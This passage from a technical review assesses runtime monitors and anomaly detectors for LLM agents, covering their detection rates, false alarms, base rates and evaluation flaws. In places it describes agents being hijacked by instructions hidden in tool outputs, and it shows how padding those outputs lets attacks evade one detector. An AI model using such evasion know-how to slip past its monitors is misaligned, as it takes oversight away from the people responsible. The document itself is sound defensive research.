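Re-prompting performed much better in this comparison, with 14.07% of runs unsafe instead of 32.7%. It also led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones than stopping at a 50% limit. Compared with no monitor, re-prompting prevented about 27 unsafe runs in every 100 and lost about 12 completed tasks. If no other effects matter, it is worthwhile whenever an unsafe run is more than 0.44 times as bad as a lost task.

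Stopping the agent at the same 10% limit prevents about 11 more unsafe runs per 100 than re-prompting does, but loses another 37 completed tasks. It is the better choice only if an unsafe run is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a lost task, which is easily true of a kitchen fire but may not be true of a scratched plate.

These figures also allow a rough check of whether ProbGuard's risk estimates were calibrated. A run can count as both unsafe and completed, but the two percentages without a monitor add up to 100%, which suggests that few runs were both. If every run was one or the other, stopping at the 70% limit prevented violations in about 11.5% of runs and task completion in about 10.4%, so only about 52% of the runs that ProbGuard stopped in time would have become unsafe. With calibrated estimates, that share would have been at least 70%, because ProbGuard only intervenes above that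 limit. The chains therefore seem to have overestimated the risk in these states, although chance differences between the two sets of runs could explain part of the gap. Such errors would not be surprising, since Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 traces.

The experiments do not include an agent like the one that reports on customer feedback. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues say they left out email, calendar and banking assistants because benchmarks for them contain little randomness, which makes violations easier to predict.

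### Warnings that ruin good runs

Re-prompting also lowered the completion rate, from 59.38% to 47.74%. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied how such losses arise in *The Intervention Paradox*. They fine-tuned a small LLM as a critic, which reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, so it reliably rated failing runs as more likely to fail than successful ones. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, a program either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning.

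On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, undoing actions reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. An agent based on GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70% with the same critic and intervention.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with three quantities. Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention, g the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with it. The success rate then changes by

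f · g − (1 − f) · d,

which is positive only if f > d/(g + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks from the benchmark ALFWorld, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B had g ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%. Intervention therefore helps only if more than 82% of runs would fail anyway. In the pilot, 89% did. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%, which is a small gain but probably not due to chance (p = 0.014).

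Both g and d include changes that happen by chance. An agent that repeats a task without any intervention may succeed on one run and fail on another, so even an intervention with no effect would appear to rescue some runs and ruin others. The 56% therefore overstates the share of good runs that the intervention itself ruined. The formula for the net change still holds because it includes chance changes in both directions.

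Better predictions would not have helped much. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, would raise the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the LLM.

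After a standard calibration correction, the critic's probabilities were still off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. The correction made almost no difference to the MiniMax agent's losses. When the program undid actions, the agent's success rate was 38% without the correction and 38.5% with it.

Interventions in the first two steps caused nearly all the damage. Typically, the agent had already found the right answer but switched to a worse strategy after the program undid its action. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening before the third step. That is reasonable for question answering, but some of SafetyDrift's recorded runs last only two steps, and an agent can send an email in its second step.

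They also recommend letting the agent finish several runs and keeping the best one. With a perfect choice between two runs, the HotPotQA success rate rose by 7 to 11 points. This is rarely an option for safety, because both runs have real effects. If the feedback agent leaks customer data in the first run, using the report from the second does not undo the leak.

More generally, the formula treats a rescued run and a ruined run as equally important. If a violation costs V and a lost task costs L, the condition for intervening becomes

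f · g · V > (1 − f) · d · L,

where f is now the share of runs with a violation and g the share of those that the intervention makes safe. A company that considers a leak 100 times as bad as a missing report can accept many ruined runs. It still needs estimates of g and d for its own agent, and a recorded trace cannot supply them, because nobody intervened in it.

### SafetyDrift's test on recorded runs

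Dhodapkar and Pishori tested SafetyDrift on tasks closer to the feedback agent's work. They wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of their four categories, and built opportunities for violations into the simulated environment. An agent based on Claude Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, ran the tasks repeatedly, producing 357 runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted the chains to 285 of these runs and tested the monitor on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation and 34 did not.

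| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| LLM judge, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| LLM judge with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

SafetyDrift raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The 95% intervals are wide because there were so few test runs, at 83–99% for detection and 5–27% for false alarms. SafetyDrift was tested only on recorded runs, where it could not interrupt the agents, so the results do not show how many violations it would have prevented or how many tasks it would have kept agents from completing.

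The comparison puts the other monitors at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. The keyword rule flags every use of a network tool, and every violation in SafetyDrift's definition involves one, so the rule should have flagged all 38 violating runs by the time of the violation. Its detection rate was only 44.7%, presumably because alarms at the violating step did not count. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the rule often reacts too late, but a program that checks an email call before executing it can still block the email at that step.

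The LLM judge had a different task from SafetyDrift. At each step, it was prompted to decide whether the current action was a violation, not whether one was likely to follow. A judge that passed every harmless step and flagged only the final email would have been correct each time but given no advance warning.

The labels are also a problem because SafetyDrift's classifier cannot read an email's contents. A judge that correctly approves the harmless report on late deliveries therefore counts as having missed a violation. SafetyDrift uses the same classifier to determine its states, so it predicts that classifier's own labels.

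This matters most for the research and communication tasks, which include client correspondence and press releases. All 100 of these runs count as violations, but in many of them the agent may have only read something sensitive and then sent the message it was supposed to send. If the monitor blocked all 100, the company would lose all of these tasks, and none of them would count toward the false alarm rate.

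### What the task category already predicts

SafetyDrift receives the task category as an input, and the category alone predicts most of the outcomes. Consider a rule that flags every data-handling and communication run at the start, flags nothing else, and ignores everything the agent does. The numbers of violations per category show how it would perform on all 357 runs:

- It would catch 80 violations in data handling and 100 in communication, which is 180 of 186, or 96.8%.
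- It would flag the 20 safe data-handling runs, which is 20 of 171, or 11.7%.

On the test set, SafetyDrift detected 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The category rule's results are probably even closer to SafetyDrift's than these figures suggest. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of categories and violations the same in the training and test sets, so the 72 test runs should include 36 violating and 4 safe runs from the two flagged categories. The category rule would then detect 36 of the 38 violations and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs, exactly as many as SafetyDrift.

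In SafetyDrift, the agent's behaviour can affect when an alarm comes but has almost no influence on which runs receive one, because the risk depends so heavily on the type of task. The risk of a violation within five steps is at least 56% in data handling and below 5% in system administration and code debugging. Any risk limit between those values therefore flags every data-handling run and none of the runs in the other two categories. SafetyDrift found the best balance within that range, at limits of about 40% to 50%. In communication tasks, the risk is already 85% at "mild", and every run ended in a violation.

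The paper does not answer this objection, because it includes no baseline that uses only the category. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the large differences between categories as a reason to fit separate chains, but those differences also make it necessary to check whether the chains add any information beyond the category itself.

Data handling is the best category for testing whether a monitor can tell safe runs from unsafe ones, since 80 of its runs contained a violation and 20 did not. If the reconstruction of the test set is correct, SafetyDrift flagged all four of the safe data-handling runs in it. SafetyDrift may still have an advantage in timing, because it can wait until the agent has read something sensitive, while a category rule interrupts the agent before it has done anything. A later alarm may save useful work and give a person more to base a judgment on, but the experiment does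 not measure either benefit.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also made the monitor's test easier by dividing the runs, rather than the tasks, between training and testing. The agent ran each task about nine times, so most test runs are of tasks that also appear in the training data. Vasudev and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the runs of a task in the same set.

An additional experiment used Claude Haiku, a smaller LLM from Anthropic, for 19 runs. It committed violations in 60% of data-handling runs, all communication runs and none of the technical ones. The violation rate again varied by category, although 19 runs are too few to rule out substantial differences between the two LLMs.

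### When violations are rare

More than half of SafetyDrift's test runs contained a violation, so 36 of its 40 alarms were correct. In ordinary use, violations should be much less common. Suppose that 1% of runs contain one and that the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 contain a violation, and the monitor detects about 95 of them;
- 9,900 are safe, and the monitor flags about 1,168 of them.

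Only 95 of the 1,263 alarms are correct, or about 7.5%. In general, if a share b of runs contains a violation, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

If one run in ten contains a violation, 47% of alarms would be correct, falling to 0.8% if one run in a thousand does. The false alarm rate estimated from the test set is uncertain. If 1% of runs contain a violation, the 95% interval for that rate alone means that anywhere from about 3% to 16% of alarms could be correct.

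Computer security has had the same problem for decades. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits intrusion detection systems. In SafetyDrift's case, detecting every violation instead of 94.7% would raise the share of correct alarms only from 7.5% to 7.9%. To make half of the alarms correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 11.8% to just under 1%.

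A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. With the invented costs from earlier, asking a person is worthwhile when the risk of a violation is above 0.2%, and a flagged run has a 7.5% risk. The 1,263 checks would cost about $25,000 and avert about $850,000 of harm. Stopping every flagged run would also be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin, because the risk must be above 4.8%. If a leak cost $5,000 instead of $10,000, that threshold would rise to 9.1%, and stopping would cost more than it saved.

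The calculation for asking a person assumes that they catch 90% of the leaks. Someone who sees about twelve false alarms for every correct one may start approving flagged actions without reading closely. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dhodapkar and Pishori tested interventions with real people, so their experiments don't measure this effect.

The false alarm rate of 11.8% also may not apply to a different mix of tasks. If the task category explains SafetyDrift's alarms, the rate was 100% in data handling and zero in technical work. A company whose agents mostly debug code would then see very few alarms and miss most of its rare violations, while one whose agents mostly process customer records would get an alarm on almost every run.

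## Unusual behaviour and forbidden behaviour

Developers can use a learned chain to estimate how likely a run in progress is to end in a violation, and to measure how much it differs from past runs. Behaviour that is improbable under a model of normal runs is an anomaly, whether or not a policy forbids it. Anomaly detection therefore works without a policy, which helps when nobody has listed everything the agent must not do. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with LLMs, notes that anomaly detection usually flags abnormal patterns without predicting whether or when a particular failure will occur.

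For the feedback agent, all four combinations are possible:

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Emails a summary of late deliveries, as in most past runs | Emails a summary that quotes customers' names, as in many past runs |
| Unusual | Translates the summary into Portuguese first, for a new client in Lisbon | Uploads the whole customer file to a public website |

A detector of unusual runs handles the late deliveries and the upload correctly, but it raises a false alarm about the translation and misses the quoted names.

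### When violations are normal

The missed names are a serious problem if an agent often breaks the policy in ordinary use. ProbGuard's household agent had unsafe outcomes in about 41% of unmonitored runs, so a model fitted to those runs would not flag the hazards as unusual. Every recorded run of SafetyDrift's communication tasks counted as a violation, so the unusual run would have been one in which the agent read something sensitive and then did not send its message.

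Developers can avoid this by fitting the model only to runs without violations, but then somebody must check the runs against a policy. *Skynet* (2026) learns only from benign runs because labelled anomalies are scarce and omit any threats missing from the list they came from. Benign runs need labelling too, although their labels are usually easier to obtain. *Skynet* also represents normal behaviour as several distinct patterns, so that legitimate but atypical runs do not count as anomalies. With enough Portuguese reports among the benign runs, translation could become one of these patterns.

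*Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead treats unusual behaviour as forbidden. It blocks any consequential tool call that is inconsistent with known legitimate runs. To decide whether a call is consistent, it traces where each argument came from, such as the user's request or the output of an untrusted tool. This could stop the upload on its first attempt, but it might also block the first Portuguese report.

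### The likelihood of a run

TriCEGAR, which sorts an agent's situations into states with a decision tree, includes a test for unusual runs. Koohestani and colleagues calculate the likelihood of a run by multiplying the probabilities of its transitions. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ by using the tools a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, the likelihood is

P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

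Such products quickly become too small for a computer to represent accurately, so the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative logarithms.

The program then compares the sum with those of past runs. If μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation, a measure of spread, it flags the new run when

sum < μ − zσ.

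The operator chooses z. If the sums roughly follow a bell curve, z = 1.645 flags about 5% of normal runs.

Here are two runs of the feedback agent, with invented probabilities in brackets:

| Tool call | Ordinary run | Logarithm | Run with two mishaps | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the customer file | complete (0.90) | −0.11 | cut off (0.10) | −2.30 |
| Search the product notes | results found (0.80) | −0.22 | results found (0.80) | −0.22 |
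| Save the summary | saved (0.90) | −0.11 | saved (0.90) | −0.11 |
| Email it outside | delivered (0.95) | −0.05 | bounced (0.05) | −3.00 |
| Sum | | −0.49 | | −5.63 |

Suppose the sums for past runs had a mean of −1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3 after four steps. The limit is −1.4 − 1.645 × 1.3 = −3.54. The ordinary run passes, and the run with the mishaps triggers an alarm even though its email never arrived. If the ordinary run's summary contained customers' names, its sum would still be −0.49, because these states do not record the names.

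Now suppose that the first three steps are ordinary, but the mail program asks for a confirmation code, which it has never done before. TriCEGAR uses raw frequencies, so it gives this transition a probability of 0. Its logarithm is minus infinity, so the run falls below any limit, whatever the other steps were. With add-one smoothing, the probability would be 1/34, the earlier figure for an outcome that never occurred in 30 visits. The logarithm would then be −3.53 and the sum −3.96, only slightly below the limit.

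These alarms can also stop over time, because TriCEGAR periodically adds new runs to its model. Suppose the states do record whether an email contains names, and the first leak comes after 100 clean emails. That leak triggers an alarm because its transition has never occurred before. Once 10 of 110 emails have leaked names, the logarithm of a leak's probability is only −2.40. An otherwise ordinary run with a leak then has a sum of −2.83 and passes, provided the limit has not moved much.

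### Comparing runs of different lengths

Every logarithm in the sum is zero or negative, so the sum never rises as a run grows. If an average step contributes −0.35, an ordinary run reaches −3.5 after 10 steps and −10.5 after 30. A single limit for all lengths would make long runs look suspicious merely because they are long.

Koohestani and colleagues therefore calculate a separate mean and standard deviation at fixed checkpoints, such as 10, 20 and 30 steps. At step 20, the program compares the current run with the first 20 steps of past runs that lasted at least that long. The feedback agent's four-step run would end before the first of these checkpoints. Each checkpoint can also raise a false alarm. If each one flags 5% of normal runs, three together flag between 5% and 15%, depending on how much the flagged runs overlap.

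The likelihood formula does not account for how unusual the agent's choice of tool is, because each factor is only the probability of a result given the tool. Suppose a coding agent nearly always tests its changes before pushing them to the live system, but pushes directly on one in 1,000 visits to a given state. If a push always leads to the same next state, its factor is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the direct push does not affect the sum. Multiplying each factor by the share of past visits to the state in which the agent chose that tool would fix this, and the direct push would then contribute −6.9.

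Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from randomised file operations and 1,000 test traces with injected anomalies, such as extreme lengths, unbalanced read/write ratios, and malformed file paths. They report that the prototype found the length and ratio anomalies but raised many false alarms about the ratio. They give no detection or false alarm rates and do not say how it did on malformed paths.

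The paper attributes the false alarms to coarse states, but the missing tool probabilities may also have contributed, since the ratio of reads to writes depends on which tool the agent chooses. It is unclear how the prototype found extremely short traces. A short run has few negative terms, so its sum is unusually high and a test for low sums cannot flag it. The paper also describes a two-sided version of the test that could flag such runs.

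None of this measures whether unusual runs break a policy. But a low likelihood does mean that the agent has gone through transitions that are rare or absent in the recorded runs, so a monitor's estimate of violation risk may rest on very little data. An operator could therefore ask a person even when the estimate is low.

### Learning what is normal from approved runs

Other detectors define normal behaviour without a Markov chain, and their developers variously use "anomaly" to mean a deviation, an error or an attack. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that claims based on agent logs have to match the reference criteria and validation procedures behind them. For these detectors, the main criterion is which of the three meanings of "anomaly" applies.

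*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly as a deviation from an agent's normal traces. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the order of the calls with their inputs and outputs, so the method needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. A program uses normal traces to work out which tools come before which, and splits each trace into short units. An LLM then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. In a clinic, for example, the agent fetches the orthopaedics checklist when a patient has knee or arm pain. A new trace is an anomaly if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one whose conditions do not hold.

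TraceAegis needs traces that somebody considers normal, but no labelled anomalies. Liu, Ruan and colleagues built two test scenarios, a clinic and a company's purchasing department, each with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. The abnormal traces include both attacks and errors. Half contain unfamiliar sequences caused by invalid requests or malicious tool responses, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

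The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of anomalies found (recall). With DeepSeek-V3 as the LLM, TraceAegis had a reported F1 of 0.965 in the clinic and 0.932 in purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for the same LLM without the learned rules. The published precision and recall imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of benign traces in the clinic and 7% in purchasing. When the program did not split the clinic traces into units, F1 fell to 0.756 because the LLM's summaries mixed up the conditions for different departments.

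TraceAegis also found 132 of 140 manipulated sequences in a security exercise at a technology company, but the paper gives no false alarm rate for it. All of these agents follow a largely fixed workflow, so their normal behaviour is easy to describe. An agent that plans its own steps would produce more unfamiliar units, many of them harmless.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) looked for two kinds of deviation: plans that do not suit the task and plans whose steps do not fit together. Advani first turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings of all the steps. Three standard anomaly detectors applied to these averages reached F1 scores of only 0.53 to 0.69. One bad step in a ten-step plan makes up only a tenth of the average, and reordering the steps does not change the average.

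Training the embeddings to match tasks with their plans raised F1 to about 0.82, but this version still ignored the order of the steps. The final model adds a recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in sequence, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs them from those numbers. Because the network was trained only on good plans, a poor reconstruction suggests that the plan is unusual.

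Advani trained the model on 5,752 good plans. For the tests, GPT-5 took other good plans and inserted one to three unsuitable steps, such as closing the music app halfway through a request about music. F1 was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other, and the overall false alarm rate was about 5%. Training required no labelled anomalies, but choosing the alarm threshold did, and GPT-5 generated those too.

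Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs and 92% of 184 failed runs from two outside collections. But Advani had no normal runs from those collections, and a detector that flagged everything from an unfamiliar source would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten, because the same 128 numbers have to represent more steps.

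### Training on labelled errors and attacks

In TrajAD, an anomaly is an error in how the agent works. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, a different team from that of TraceAegis, distinguish three types:

- the agent fails the task through bad reasoning or a wrong action;
- it completes the task with unnecessary steps;
- it continues although the task is impossible or already finished.

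By this definition, a feedback agent is anomalous if it reads the same file twice, but can be normal if it leaks customer data without taking unnecessary steps. The first type overlaps with predicting task failure, but TrajAD also has to identify the step where the error began, so that the agent can retry from the point before it.

This requires labels for both the verdict and the step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues produced them automatically by inserting an error at a known step of a good run and having an LLM continue from there. Pairing each altered run with its original gave 63,484 runs, half of them normal. People who reviewed 500 of them agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled location in 94.5%.

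They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, on these runs. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, rose from 70.4% to 81.8%. The share of runs in which it identified the error exactly rose from 5.5% to 53.8%, so a rollback based on its output would still often go to the wrong step. When training left out tasks in simulated physical environments, the model detected errors in those tasks almost as well as a model trained on all the tasks, with a macro-F1 of 83.1% against 83.8%. Exact identification transferred less well, at 38.3% against 52.5%.

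*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) presents detectors for attacks in which someone has tampered with a tool's inputs, outputs or both. The detectors classify a session after it has ended, so they can support an investigation but cannot block an action. The main dataset has 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions, and training uses labels for both.

A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.64 with only the tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each set of arguments, and 0.917 with embeddings of the arguments and responses. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 0.975 with the same embeddings. These attacks mostly change what a call contains rather than which tools the agent uses, so a Markov chain whose states record only tool names would probably miss many of them.

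Checking content did not reveal every attack either. In one test, a network detected 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that changed inputs alone. Replacing a single file path barely changes an embedding. The results may also be too favourable, because all the attacked sessions came from one LLM while the benign ones came from eight. The detector may have learned to recognise that LLM's style.

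Zavrak found another source of inflated results. When sessions from the same task could appear in both training and test data, the AUROC without content rose from 0.64 to 0.898. The network had apparently learned which tools belonged to which task. SafetyDrift's evaluation has the same weakness.

He also tested whether training a network on benign sessions first would reduce the number of labels it needed. It did not, and with 5% of the labels the AUROC was 0.556 with this step and 0.707 without it. With all the labels, the two versions were nearly equal. Both were eventually trained on labelled attacks, so the experiment does not show how well a detector trained only on benign sessions would do.

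### New tools, rare attacks and disguises

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations, including those of all four detectors above. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its share. They then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs. In the attacked runs, instructions hidden in a tool's output redirect the agent.

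One detector, a logistic regression based on tool counts and general features of behaviour, had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. A test set with few unusual but allowed runs therefore makes a detector look better than it is.

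New tools cause a similar problem, since a tool can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. Abbasi and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sequences of tool names, then hid more and more of the names from it. With every name hidden, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network had not learned how to respond to unknown tools because its training data never included any. Replacing a fifth of the names with "unknown" during training kept the false alarm rate at 5–7%, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794.

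None of the detectors trained on the AgentDrift benchmark did better than chance on another benchmark, AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that involves no training on either, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It prompts an LLM to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, which is closer to checking a policy than to measuring how unusual a run is. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 10% of its alarms would be correct with Llama 3.3 70B as the LLM, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

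Attackers may also be able to make a forbidden run look usual. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to have shorter tool outputs than normal ones. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each output that contained hidden instructions, the logistic regression detected 3% of attacks, down from 77%. They tested only the effect on the detector, and the longer text might also make the agent less likely to follow the hidden instructions.

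## Failing runs and difficult tasks

An agent can behave normally and obey every policy but still fail its task. Several monitors therefore use a partial trace to estimate the probability that the run will fail. They resemble monitors of violation risk, but their training data is easier to obtain because benchmarks usually check task completion automatically, while labelling violations requires a written policy.

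Failing a task is different from violating a policy. If the feedback agent emails the right client a clear report that quotes customers' names, it completes the task but violates the policy. If the mail program is down and the agent gives up, it fails the task without a violation.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 359 agent runs against five rules, one of which requires a refund to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The runs took place in the online shop of τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

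| | Broke a rule | No violation found |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 21 | 244 |
| Task failed | 19 | 75 |

A perfect failure predictor would flag all 94 failed runs but miss 21 of the 40 runs that broke a rule, because those 21 runs succeeded. Failure is still a weak sign of a violation, since 20% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 8% of successful runs. In most of the 21 runs, the shop's software apparently rejected an offending call, so some of these violations may have been only attempts.

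### Ranking runs with AUROC

The usual measure for failure predictors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each failed run is paired with each successful run, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the predictor assigns the failed run the higher risk.

Suppose a monitor gives two failed runs risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three successful runs risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one failed and one successful run. The failed run at 0.8 is above all three successful runs, and the one at 0.4 is above two of them. The failed run therefore has the higher risk in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, so a monitor that gives every run the same risk scores 0.5.

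### Surprise as a sign of failure

Cho and colleagues, whose automaton has one state for each activity, look for failure in how surprising a run is. If the agent performs the activities a₁, …, a_T from the states q₁, …, q_T, the cross-entropy of the run is

CE = −(1/T) · [log₂ P(a₁ | q₁) + … + log₂ P(a_T | q_T)].

This is the average surprise per step, in bits. It resembles TriCEGAR's sum of logarithms, but it divides by T, which makes runs of different lengths comparable, and its probabilities cover the agent's choice of tool.

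If a run has four steps with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, their surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 1 bits, and the cross-entropy is 1.25. If the last step instead has a probability of 1/32, its surprise is 5 bits and the cross-entropy rises to 2.25. In a run of 100 steps, the same change would add only 0.04. Cho and colleagues therefore also record the largest single surprise, the share of very surprising steps and the change between the two halves of the run.

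Comparing a run's cross-entropy under a model of failed runs with its cross-entropy under a model of successful ones is provably the best possible test for failure, under certain assumptions. One is that both kinds of run have the Markov property over the models' states. On runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, such a likelihood comparison had an AUROC of only 0.626. Cross-entropy by itself scored 0.452, slightly worse than chance. About five in six of these runs fail, so the failing runs may be the typical ones.

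The best results come from a classifier that combines the surprise measures with many other features, such as how often the agent visited each state and how many errors occurred there. On held-out runs, its AUROC was 0.799 for SWE-agent and 0.941 for customer service at a telecom company. It scored 0.894 on ATBench, the only dataset labeled for safety rather than task success.

The automaton's contribution seems modest. With a simpler classifier on SWE-agent, features from the automaton gave an AUROC of 0.813, while activity counts and general statistics such as run length gave 0.793. Both figures come from complete traces. In another test on SWE-agent, the AUROC was 0.656 after a quarter of the run, 0.726 halfway through and 0.773 for complete traces.

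Cho and colleagues built a monitor for use during a run from simple rules, such as a limit on how much the agent goes in circles. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of the failing runs, on average after 32% of the run, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.904. But 84.3% of these runs fail, and Cho and colleagues point out that flagging every run at the first step would score 0.914. The monitor's figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. With a much stricter threshold for flagging an agent that goes in circles, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures.

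### The comparison with ProbGuard

Cho and colleagues also compared their classifier with ProbGuard on five datasets. These datasets have no predicates such as "the stove is on", so Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard with the agent's latest activity as its state. In place of violations, they marked the one to ten activities most typical of failed runs as unsafe. The chain gave the probability of reaching an unsafe activity within 3 to 50 steps. They scored each run by its highest probability and kept the best of 20 settings for each dataset.

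ProbGuard's average AUROC was 0.641, and the classifier's was 0.817. The classifier scored higher on all five datasets, by 12 to 23 percentage points.

This is weak evidence about ProbGuard as a safety monitor. ProbGuard's predicates normally encode an expert's knowledge of what is dangerous, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. An activity such as "edit" is a poor substitute because successful agents also edit files.

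They attribute the gap partly to ProbGuard's states having too few visits. This explanation is hard to follow, because a chain with one state per activity has about as many states as their own automaton. A more likely reason is that their classifier learned from success labels how to weigh dozens of features, while the rebuilt ProbGuard had only one probability for each run.

### PrefixGuard's early warnings

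PrefixGuard turns every step of a training run into an example, using only the run's final label, success or failure. For a horizon of H steps, the partial trace after a given step is positive if the run failed and had at most H steps left. In a failed run of 20 steps with H = 3, the partial traces after steps 17 to 20 are positive and the earlier ones are negative, even if the agent made its decisive mistake at step 5. With no limit on the horizon, all 20 are positive, including those from before any mistake.

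The program converts each step (the action, the tool, its arguments and the result) into word frequencies and assigns it to one of 16 or 32 event types that it learns during training. A recurrent network reads these events and updates the estimated risk of failure after each step. Huang and colleagues also build a small automaton from the same events by merging partial traces with similar failure rates. These automata had 5 to 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the network's predictive score.

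To set the alarm threshold, Huang and colleagues use a separate set of successful runs and aim to flag at most 10% of them. They then measure three things on the test runs:

- the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm before the last step;
- recall is the share of failed runs with an alarm before the last step;
- lead is the share of a failed run that remains at the first alarm, or zero if there is no alarm.

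For example, a failed run of 20 steps with its first alarm at step 13 has a lead of 7/20, or 35%. The table gives the results with a three-step horizon and with no horizon limit.

| Benchmark | Recall | False alarm rate | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% / 66% | 7% / 9% | 4% / 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% / 88% | 12% / 11% | 17% / 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% / 70% | 9% / 10% | 6% / 56% |
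| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% / 88% | 10% / 11% | 22% / 62% |

With the short horizon, alarms can come too late to be useful. WebArena runs last nine steps on average, so a lead of 4% is less than half a step.

Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with an older type of recurrent network, three log anomaly detectors and an LLM judge. Their main measure was average precision, for which the chance level is the share of positive examples. PrefixGuard beat the older network and the log anomaly detectors on every benchmark at every horizon they tried. On WebArena with a three-step horizon, PrefixGuard scored 0.836 and the older network scored 0.483, compared with a chance level of 0.298.

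Much of this lead probably comes from richer input, because the older network received only the name and status of each tool. A network that read the full step records without sorting them into event types did slightly better than PrefixGuard. A network that kept no memory of the order of steps also did slightly better than PrefixGuard on two of the four benchmarks.

A bigger concern is that every task in the test runs also occurs in the training runs. The network could learn that a certain customer's request usually ends in failure and raise the alarm as soon as it recognises the request. Huang and colleagues write that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks.

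### Recognising a hard task

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that much of failure predictors' AUROC may come from recognising hard tasks. They cite a program by Ge and colleagues that predicts success from static properties of the task, before the agent starts. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and a version that used only the problem description reached 0.786. Cho and colleagues' 0.799 for complete SWE-agent traces is between the two, although the sets of runs differ.

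Two bugs in the Django web framework show how this can happen. An agent attempted each of them ten times, and solved one bug nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor ignores the traces and gives every run the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9. There are ten failed and ten successful runs, so 100 pairs:

- in 81 pairs, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the order is right;
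- in one pair it is the other way round, so the order is wrong;
- in 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task, which makes a tie.

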